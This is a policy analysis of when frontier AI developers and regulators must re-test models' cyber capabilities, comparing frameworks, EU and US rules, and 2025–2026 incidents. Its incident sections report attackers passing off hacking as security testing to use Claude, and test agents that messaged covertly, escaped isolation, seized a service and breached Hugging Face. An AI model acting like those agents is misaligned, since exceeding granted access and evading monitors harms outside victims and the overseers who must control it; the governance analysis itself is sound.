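Microsoft will repeat its deeper assessment after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". This wording is broad enough to include the customer's scaffold, since a model's risk changes when people learn to do more with it. But Microsoft's examples are narrower. Significant fine-tuning and giving customers the ability to fine-tune are again changes to the product.

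| Part | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A new version with material gains; monitoring may prompt an update | A significant release, or a change such as a major incident | A material change in a deployed model's risk profile | An update, serious incident, riskier use or doubt about the basis for acceptance |
| Baseline | The last version to have a full assessment | The last preparedness report | The last deeper assessment | The basis for accepting the risk |
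| Threshold | Could "materially undermine" the justification | "Materially alters" the assessment | "Material", with no number for evidence from use | "Materially" changed, with no number |
| Person responsible | The "appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Executive officers or delegates decide on deployment; nobody named to order a retest | Unnamed "risk owners" |
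| Deadline | None | "Promptly" for the report | None after new evidence; a first check every six months | None after new evidence; a full assessment every year |
| Test to be run | Early warning evaluations for a qualifying new version | Two-stage cyber tests for releases; none specified after an incident | A deeper capability assessment | A smaller evaluation, which is optional |
| Consequence | A response plan at an alert threshold | An updated report, and mitigations if risk is high | A new rating, and more safeguards if it is high or critical | Possible mitigations or an updated report |

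Meta is the only one of the four to name the roles responsible for both the assessment and the report. By contrast, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls Google DeepMind's new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. That criticism is fair, because an employee with worrying evidence could not tell from the published text who has to decide how to respond.

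### The EU Code's duty to reassess

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the most advanced developers should do throughout a model's life. Its safety and security chapter lists cyber offence among four risks that every developer the chapter covers must assess.

Under the chapter, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses itself but must describe and justify in its safety framework. These points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, how much computing power users can use on a task, or the model's "affordances", meaning the tools and permissions it has. A developer could therefore promise a quick cyber test every six months or whenever it raises the token limit tenfold. METR (2025) published a public-domain example framework,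 based mainly on the Code, that companies can adapt when writing down their own trigger points.

The developer must also monitor the model after release to gather information about its capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searching software repositories and known malware for signs of use. The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Access to a version with fewer safeguards is especially useful for evaluating cyber capabilities.

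The results can then force a larger assessment. The chapter contains the rule that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adopts for models subject to EU law, under which a developer must update its Model Report once its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The chapter's examples go further than OpenAI's:

- A condition has occurred that the developer had named in advance as one that would undermine its reasoning.
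- The model's capabilities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
- People use the model differently, or it has become part of different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- Something has shown that the earlier evaluations were materially inaccurate or no longer apply to real conditions.

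When these grounds exist, the developer must also carry out a full risk assessment, which includes state-of-the-art model evaluations. The developer need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

The customer's scaffold fits at least three of these examples, because the model's tools and the way it is used have changed, and a result from real networks contradicts the original test. The developer could hardly claim the old cyber evaluation was still appropriate, so it would have to test the model's hacking ability again, even though it had released nothing new and perhaps no damage had occurred.

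The chapter is weaker on timing. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment before putting the change on the market. If the evidence comes from use, the developer only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds. The six-monthly updates for a developer's most capable models have the same exceptions as OpenAI's. The word "materially" also leaves the size of the change to judgement, and the developer is the first to judge it.

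The Code does fairly well on the other parts of the seven-part checklist. The Model Report serves as a baseline and the full assessment as a test. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must respond, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The developer must also assign responsibility for these risks across the company, but the Code doesn't name an official who has to order a new cyber test.

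### How binding the Code is

The Code is voluntary, but it explains how to meet binding duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies subject to that article. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

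Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, and must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of doing so. Meta can therefore choose a different procedure for handling evidence from use, but it can't ignore the risk.

This makes xAI's optional evaluations look odd. The chapter says that signatories *will* run lighter evaluations at their trigger points, while xAI's framework says only that xAI *may*. OpenAI also uses "may". Either company might do more than it publicly commits to, but an outside reader can't assume so.

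The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Older models that customers still use may therefore get less scrutiny until then.

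The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the EU's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can evaluate the model even if the company doesn't agree that its old test is out of date. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access to a model.

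The Commission would still need some reason to look, and it may not have one if the only evidence of drift is in a developer's private logs.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

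Those developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". These criteria trigger changes to the framework, not a re-evaluation of the model. A company could find its cyber policy inadequate and publish a better one without testing the model that prompted the change. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with an explanation, within 30 days.

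SB 53 comes closer to requiring tests in its rule on modified models. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but each company must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

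Google DeepMind's two conditions for later versions serve this purpose, and its framework uses the phrase "substantial modification" when introducing them. Companies can therefore set different tests for the same legal term. More importantly, all these tests concern what the developer deploys. A customer's scaffold doesn't produce a modified version of the model, so SB 53 would not require a new disclosure however much the scaffold improved the model's hacking.

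Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This reporting requirement doesn't oblige them to repeat a cyber evaluation each quarter.

SB 53 can still make a voluntary trigger binding, because California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. A company that promises to run a cyber test within 21 days of a confirmed intrusion can be held to that promise, but there is very little to enforce if the company says only that it may run one at an appropriate time. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer "may", even though precise rules would protect the public more.

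New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). As amended, it largely follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it has no separate rule requiring a new evaluation in response to evidence from use.

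Illinois adds an audit requirement. How much this helps with re-testing will depend on the standard auditors apply. If they use the company's own framework, they could fault a company for missing a six-monthly check it had promised, but not a company that had reserved the right to decide whether to test.

### Reporting an incident and testing a model

A company with a duty to report must tell the authorities what happened, what caused it and how the company responded. It can do this without re-testing the model. A duty to re-test would require it to find out, under controlled conditions, what the model can do, including things that no customer has yet done with it.

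| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
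| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines for a first report start only when a company learns of an incident, so they don't help if the company takes months to notice it in its own transcripts. The EU Code also calls for follow-up reports at least every four weeks until a serious incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California and the EU Code also define reportable incidents differently. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If the customer in the example broke into several company networks and stole data, but nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion, the developer might have nothing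 to report in California. The same break-ins could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code and require a report within five days.

Only the EU rules connect the incident with an assessment, through the duty to update the Model Report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no equivalent step. Nor is there one in the ordinary meaning of an audit, which checks whether a company did what it had to do. (Whether companies did run new cyber tests after the incidents of 2025 and 2026 is the subject of the next section.)

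There is a reasonable case for leaving tests out of an incident law. Many incidents come from a stolen password or a badly configured network and show little about a model's ability. Requiring a full evaluation after each one would take up scarce specialists' time and might make companies less willing to report borderline cases. But a law could require companies to decide in writing whether an incident contradicts the last evaluation, and to test again only if it does. This would take little work, and the regulator could check it.

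### What outsiders inside the companies can see

Outside evaluators may notice drift that the company missed or did not want to pursue. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

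OpenAI's agreement with four outside organisations and METR's work at Anthropic already give evaluators much more information than the public gets, and can include access to monitoring systems. These evaluators could make the comparison that a re-evaluation trigger depends on, by checking what investigators have seen a model do in use against the results of its last cyber evaluation.

But none of the reported assignments gives an evaluator the right to order a new hacking test. Companies can also restrict what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with some of its forecasts. Embedded evaluators can ask better-informed questions than regulators can, but they have less power to require answers.

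Auditors may get similar access under the White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September but Microsoft did not. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor who found that a company had ignored strong evidence from use could presumably raise it with the board committee, which might then tell management to run the test. If the committee declined, the auditor could not use the accord to compel a test. Companies could strengthen the accord by letting the auditor call for a cyber evaluation when evidence from use contradicts the last result, and by requiring the board to explain any refusal in writing.

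## Did warning signs in 2025 and 2026 lead to new cyber assessments?

Judging by what the companies have published, warning signs almost never led to new cyber assessments. In 2025, criminals and spies used Claude to break into organisations, and in 2026 models from four developers broke into outside systems during tests. Between them, the developers banned accounts, built classifiers, stopped evaluations and paused training. But none seems to have cited one of these events as the reason for publishing a new finding about a model's hacking ability.

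### The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped to find targets, get into their networks and choose what to steal. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes.

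Anthropic gave no figure for Claude's share of this work and no count of its errors or failed attempts. It also didn't give the date it first noticed the campaign, so outsiders can't work out how long the response took. The company banned the accounts, built a classifier for this kind of activity, added a new detection method and passed technical details to the authorities. These are all improvements to safeguards, and Anthropic announced no new capability test.

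The espionage campaign gave Anthropic a better reason to run a new cyber assessment. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group (GTG-1002 in its naming). The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, told the affected organisations and the authorities, and published its findings on 13 November.

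Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. The attackers had built a scaffold that split the work into small tasks, and they passed the work off as legitimate security testing. Claude claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

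The 80 to 90% figure is hard to use as a measure of capability because it describes how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult it was. The few decisions humans made could have included the most important ones.

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, questioned how attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont argued that the attackers had not invented anything new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators that other companies could use to check its claims. Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected its announcement to thousands of requests, often several per second.

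These doubts are a reason both to be careful with the 80 to 90% figure and to test Claude again. If the attackers got more out of Claude than other people could, their scaffold was probably the reason, and Anthropic could have rerun its cyber evaluations with a similar one. If Claude had only been running familiar tools, the new results would have been similar to the old ones.

Neither campaign could have changed a formal cyber rating, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic did say, when describing the espionage campaign, that it was struck by how quickly such capabilities had developed at scale. That is close to a capability signal, since the company was comparing what it saw in use with what it had expected. It again responded by announcing better detection and classifiers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days after the report and tested it for hacking, but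 it would have tested a new model anyway.

### Two months of signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems while working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without its usual classifiers so it could measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

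ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for other ways to pass and found each other in the process. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

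OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this behaviour to training runs in May. The table combines its dates with those in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to a shared internal software service, the first known case | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the service | No response reported |
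| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and used strangers' exposed credentials on Hugging Face | A team saw messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during a cyber evaluation | An alert led responders to the evaluation; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Found the takeover and took the service offline |
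| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert came at 12:03 UTC; staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | Connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and then the public |

OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. The alert on 19 July was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. If the agents had left OpenAI's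 systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise it was responsible.

### What a clear trigger would have caught

Under the hypothetical trigger in the first section, one confirmed case of a model breaking into a defended network without human steering requires a decision within three days. Some of the earlier events would have met or nearly met this trigger.

The notes of 12 and 13 May would not prompt a new cyber evaluation. Agents were asking each other for missing files, using access OpenAI had given them. That is strange behaviour, and a good alignment team would want to know about it, but it provides little evidence about hacking ability.

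By 26 May the evidence was stronger, because agents had exploited a flaw to reach the internet and a team at OpenAI had seen some of what they were doing. Exploiting one flaw in one internal service may not count as breaking into a defended network. But it would have met a slightly lower threshold for a new evaluation, and OpenAI would then have had more than six weeks before the breach, provided that the team had to report what it saw to whoever decides on new evaluations. As it was, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered.

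The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other systems. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which makes the on-call staff's advice easier to understand. However, these agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network, and they had taken over the service the day before. OpenAI only discovered the takeover on 5 July. A rule requiring someone to explain the scan within three days might well have uncovered the takeover in June.

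The clearest case is the discovery on 5 July, which confirmed to OpenAI that agents had used a previously unknown flaw to take administrator control of a real service without being told to. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. It also fixed the weaknesses it had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

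A three-day deadline would have been too slow here, because the decision would not have been due until 8 July. The trigger would have prevented the breach only if it had also kept the evaluations off until someone decided.

ExploitGym was itself a cyber capability evaluation, which complicates any rule about retesting. Running the same test again in the same environment is roughly what OpenAI did on 7 July. After a warning sign like this, the developer has to secure the test environment before measuring the model.

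OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter post published the same day says that they "should have". OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be a little generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve those monitors. OpenAI also had more than a day's warning at the time, since people at the company saw signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

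Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked this part of the account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and studied the attack in detail, but their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI has not published who was on the team that saw the activity in May, whom they told or what they recommended.

### Did the breach change OpenAI's assessment of its models?

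People disagreed about whether the breach was new evidence of capability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents used at least three previously unknown flaws. It argues that this wasn't surprising, because benchmarks and expert assessments already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI's models were at the Critical level in cyber.

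Both could be right, because a trigger depends on the developer's own baseline. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the research model, so what Epoch AI expected from public benchmarks could still have surprised OpenAI. The attack was a reason for OpenAI to revise its estimate.

OpenAI seemed to accept that it had learned something about capability from the incident. Its disclosure said that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings" (OpenAI, 2026). Its technical report says the incident showed that agents can work together to successfully attack "hardened production environments". This is very close to the Preparedness Framework's second definition of Critical, under which people provide only a high-level goal, although nobody had given these agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face.

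It isn't clear that the research model should be called Critical. Strangers had left working credentials on the internet, which made the attack easier. The agents used far more computing power for their reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. The framework's definition is written for a model, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to several hundred copies sharing their discoveries. An ordinary evaluation that gives each agent its own sealed machine would miss this ability, so a retest would need to include a group of agents working together.

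GPT-5.6 Sol is the more relevant model for deciding when to re-evaluate, because customers were already using it. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had worked out, and ran code on a Hugging Face production server. Repeating an attack is weaker evidence of capability than discovering one, but this attack succeeded against a real company, and OpenAI could have published a new cyber assessment of Sol.

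OpenAI does not appear to have done so for either model. Its August report says the investigation and repairs went through its established governance processes, but doesn't give a capability rating for the research model or a revised one for Sol. The SAG may have reached a conclusion that OpenAI hasn't published.

After the incident, OpenAI built one new evaluation, which measures how readily a model attacks surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Such attacks were more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software from the ordinary ChatGPT product. This result is reassuring about normal use of the product, but it is much weaker evidence about customers who want the model to attack something, because the evaluation measures the model's tendency to attack rather than its ability.

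OpenAI responded to the breach mostly by stopping or delaying work. It blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and delayed some of its other frontier training until late August. Blocking ExploitGym was sensible, but it temporarily left OpenAI without one of its hardest cyber tests when it had the most reason to doubt its earlier results.

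Astra's Critical rating came soon after the breach, but the breach does not appear to have caused it. OpenAI writes that it strengthened its safeguards in response to the incident "and, separately," because of Astra's capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* likewise attributes the pause in work on Astra to internal evaluations of that model. The two events may still be connected, because a model from Astra's family was involved in the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI stresses that this was a distinct model with different later training, but employees who had just seen what it did would probably have examined Astra more closely.

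### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three breaches of its own, all involving the test environment of the security company Irregular. It disclosed them just over a week after OpenAI's announcement (Fortune, 2026).

The earliest intrusion dated back to April. The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to report them. But Anthropic found the evidence within days of deciding to search its records. If it had run the same search every month, it would probably have found the first case by May.

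Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations when it found the first suspicious transcripts. Quartz (2026) dates the halt to "Thursday, July 24", but July 24 was a Friday, so the halt came either two or three days after OpenAI's disclosure. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database, also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes.

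These breaches are weaker evidence of hacking ability than OpenAI's. The test environments were misconfigured, so Claude didn't have to defeat a working barrier to get out. Because Anthropic didn't identify the organisations, outsiders can't judge how well defended they were. Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but that isn't a reliable success rate, because the great majority of runs may never have come near a real target.

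In one of the three breaches, an internal research model stopped once it had confirmed that its target was real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but said that it "would need to perform more testing" to be confident. Anthropic therefore saw a need for new tests after the incident, although these would examine whether a model recognises when to stop, and it set no date for them. It also engaged METR to carry out an outside review.

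The incidents contributed to the higher risk rating in one formal assessment, Anthropic's August Risk Report. Of these cases, this came closest to the result a re-evaluation trigger is meant to produce, but the company revised its view of the risk without announcing a new measurement of how well its models can hack. Anthropic was running hacking challenges again by the time of the Opus 5.5 trials, but it ran those trials because it was extending access for security professionals.

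The late discovery may also have affected a government decision. Quartz reports that earlier in July the US government lifted export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls, which followed concerns about the models' cyber capabilities, had led to an 18-day shutdown. Anthropic seems to have found the breaches only after the controls were lifted. If so, officials made the decision without knowing that Claude models had already broken into three organisations.

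### Meta and Google

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at two other companies. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a cyber test run by Irregular, again because of a misconfiguration. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found publicly available login details in the other two, methods that take more persistence than skill.

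Google disclosed its case about four months after it happened, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU doesn't report when Google first learned of it, or whether either company tested its model again.

Of these companies, Anthropic is the best example of learning from someone else's incident. It checked its own records because of a competitor's failure, without a customer complaint or an alert of its own. Similarly, under the EU Code of Practice, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model can oblige a developer to reassess its own. Anthropic's search shows that the first step of such a rule can be quick, but the search lacked an agreed point at which its findings would lead to a new capability test.

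### The release delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed several delays at Anthropic in one essay, and some of the coverage conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the six-week delay applies to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the delay applies to pretraining, which moved from November to January.

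Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also makes clear that the pause on releases is a separate decision. Anthropic postponed the general release of some new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers were, in Amodei's words quoted by Johnson, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

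This finding was about how well Anthropic's classifiers catch people trying to misuse a model, not what the model can do without safeguards. The Opus 5.5 trials showed that those two results can differ widely. If Anthropic improves its classifiers and then releases the postponed models, the models will be as good at hacking as they were before the pause.

Capability still played a part in the decision, since Anthropic would have had no reason to want a higher standard unless it already believed that the new models were more capable. But nothing in Amodei's remarks suggests that this belief came from watching customers use a released model. He also said that Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model while it "continued testing". The tests may have included hacking, but he didn't specify.

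The pause has some of what a good trigger needs. Anthropic compared a safeguard with a standard, found that it fell short, and held back products at some cost to itself before anyone outside the company had been harmed. But it did not publish the standard, the classifiers' results, the names of the postponed models or the date of the decision. Scripps News points out that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Without knowing the standard, outsiders can't tell why those models were acceptable and the postponed ones were not.

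### The cases compared

The last column covers only tests of what a model can do. Where a developer announced other tests, the table names them.

| Case | When the developer noticed | Whom it told | Time taken | New capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude, 2025 | Not published | Authorities, then the public | Not published | None announced |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Mid-September | Affected organisations, authorities, then the public | 10 days to investigate; about 2 months to publish | None announced |
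| Early signs at OpenAI, 2026 | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Response staff; the software's maker on 6 July | 2 days from finding the takeover to restarting evaluations | None announced; the same evaluations restarted |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | 19–20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | 8 days from the breach to an alert; 2 more to disclosure | No new rating published; a new test of how readily models attack infrastructure |
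| Anthropic's test breaches, 2026 | By 23 or 24 July | The public on 30 July; METR as reviewer | About 3 months to notice; about a week to disclose | None announced; Anthropic said that behaviour needed more testing |
| Meta's test breach, 2026 | Not reported | The public on 5 August | Not reported | None reported |
| Google's test breaches, 2026 | Not reported | The public on 18 September | About 4 months from breach to disclosure | None reported |
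| Anthropic's release pause, 2026 | Not published | The public on 30 November | Not published | None announced; the finding concerned classifiers |

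## How can a vague trigger leave a change unaddressed?

A vague trigger lets a developer leave a large change in a model untested without breaking any rule. Several small gains can each fall below a standard that they would exceed together, and an investigator can treat a model's surprising success as a problem with one customer rather than a sign of what the model can do. Even when people at the company understand the evidence, the policy may not assign anyone to act on it, or may assign someone who wants to keep the product on sale. A new test may also seem pointless if the model already has the highest rating.

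### Small updates that add up

Suppose a model can complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, and three updates each multiply that length by 1.3. After the third update, the model can complete tasks of about 2 hours and 12 minutes, or 2.2 times the original length. A developer would see this full increase if it compared each version with the last one it tested for hacking, but would see only three modest gains if it compared each version with the previous one.

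Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose listed risks it has already analysed in public. Each published analysis therefore raises the baseline to the newest model it covers. If three updates each make a model 1.3 times as capable, and Anthropic publishes nothing after the first two, it must compare the third with the original. The third is about 2.2 times as capable, which would probably count as significant. But if Anthropic publishes an analysis after every update, it compares each version only with the one before, and a gain of 1.3 times might never count.

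The policy does not require Anthropic's analyses to cover cyber capabilities. A report on biological weapons and sabotage could therefore reset the baseline for a model whose hacking ability nobody had measured since the first version. Resetting the baseline would be harmless if every analysis included a new cyber test, because Anthropic would then have measured the change at each step. Anthropic does publish cyber results in its system cards, which makes such a gap less likely in practice.

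Small gains in capability can come in quick succession. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that three to six months between Risk Reports is a long time when new models arrive every two months. If each release multiplied a capability by 1.3, six releases in a year would multiply it by about 4.8. Mowshowitz also notes that version 3 of the policy dropped the effective-compute checkpoints, which would eventually have required an assessment after enough small gains.

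OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A company that has come to expect a 30% gain from each update won't be surprised by another, so steady progress may never qualify. OpenAI's broader rule can apply to gradual progress because it covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. But staff can't judge that chance well without testing how capable the model already is.

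Google DeepMind avoids much of this problem by comparing a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. The paper *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests a safety buffer, a conservative allowance for what better elicitation would add to a test result. A developer could count the gains from small updates against this buffer and test again once it was used up. With a twofold buffer, the third update in the example would require a test. Anthropic found a sixfold buffer impractical, so developers would need to choose the size with some care.

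### A ban closes the case

Suppose an abuse investigator finds a customer whose agent broke into a defended network without human steering. The investigator's job is usually to identify the customer, stop them and warn the victim. OpenAI's framework describes user monitoring in much the same way. Its possible safeguards include blocking or permanently banning users who break its rules and contacting law enforcement. OpenAI would judge these safeguards by how accurately monitors detect misuse, how fast staff enforce the rules and how soon they fix a new jailbreak.

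A team could do well on all of these measures without checking what the model did against its last evaluation. A ban stops one customer, but the model remains just as capable for everyone else, and the next attacker may be harder to spot. Anthropic's announced responses to the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025 were mostly of this kind.

OpenAI comes close to making the connection in one line, which mentions expanding human investigation "to track capabilities that pose a risk of severe harm". The line appears in a list of protections against malicious users, so most readers would take it to mean watching for misuse of abilities OpenAI already knows about, though it could also mean that investigators should look for new ones.

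A small change to the paperwork would remove the doubt. Before closing a case, the investigator would record whether the model did anything its last evaluation suggested it couldn't do, and would send every case where it did to the people who run cyber evaluations.

### No owner and no deadline

Someone then has to be responsible for responding to the investigator's note. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the outside grading from December 2025, gave one developer 23% for how it monitors whether its safeguards keep working. The developer allowed for updates to its safety cases and safeguards "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The graders commended it for having a post-deployment process but wanted more detail on what would make an update necessary. Similar wording survives in the 2026 revisions, which came after the grade. Google DeepMind, for example, still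 promises to run its risk process after deployment "as appropriate".

The developer's sentence also leaves out who makes this judgment. Someone has to read the monitoring records and decide what they mean. If the policy doesn't name that person, the investigator may assume that the head of cyber evaluations will ask for a test, the head of cyber evaluations may wait for the safety committee, and the committee may never hear of the case. The change can then go untested even though everyone acted reasonably and nobody broke the policy.

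When a company promises to reassess "as needed", it sets no deadline, so outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation is three months overdue or the company is still considering it.

### Answering for the launch

The people who could order a new test often have reasons not to. At OpenAI, whoever makes the final decision on a launch also appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and provides the resources to carry out the framework. OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm. A new test after release is particularly awkward because a bad result may imply that the launch was a mistake, and the product already has paying customers.

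Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how much version 2 of the framework obliges OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's safety committee to do. They used affordance theory, which studies how an object's design makes certain actions easier or harder for particular people. They sorted passages by whether each one requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action by these groups. People can find ways around all of these except demands and refusals. They also matched the dangers OpenAI evaluates to the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks.

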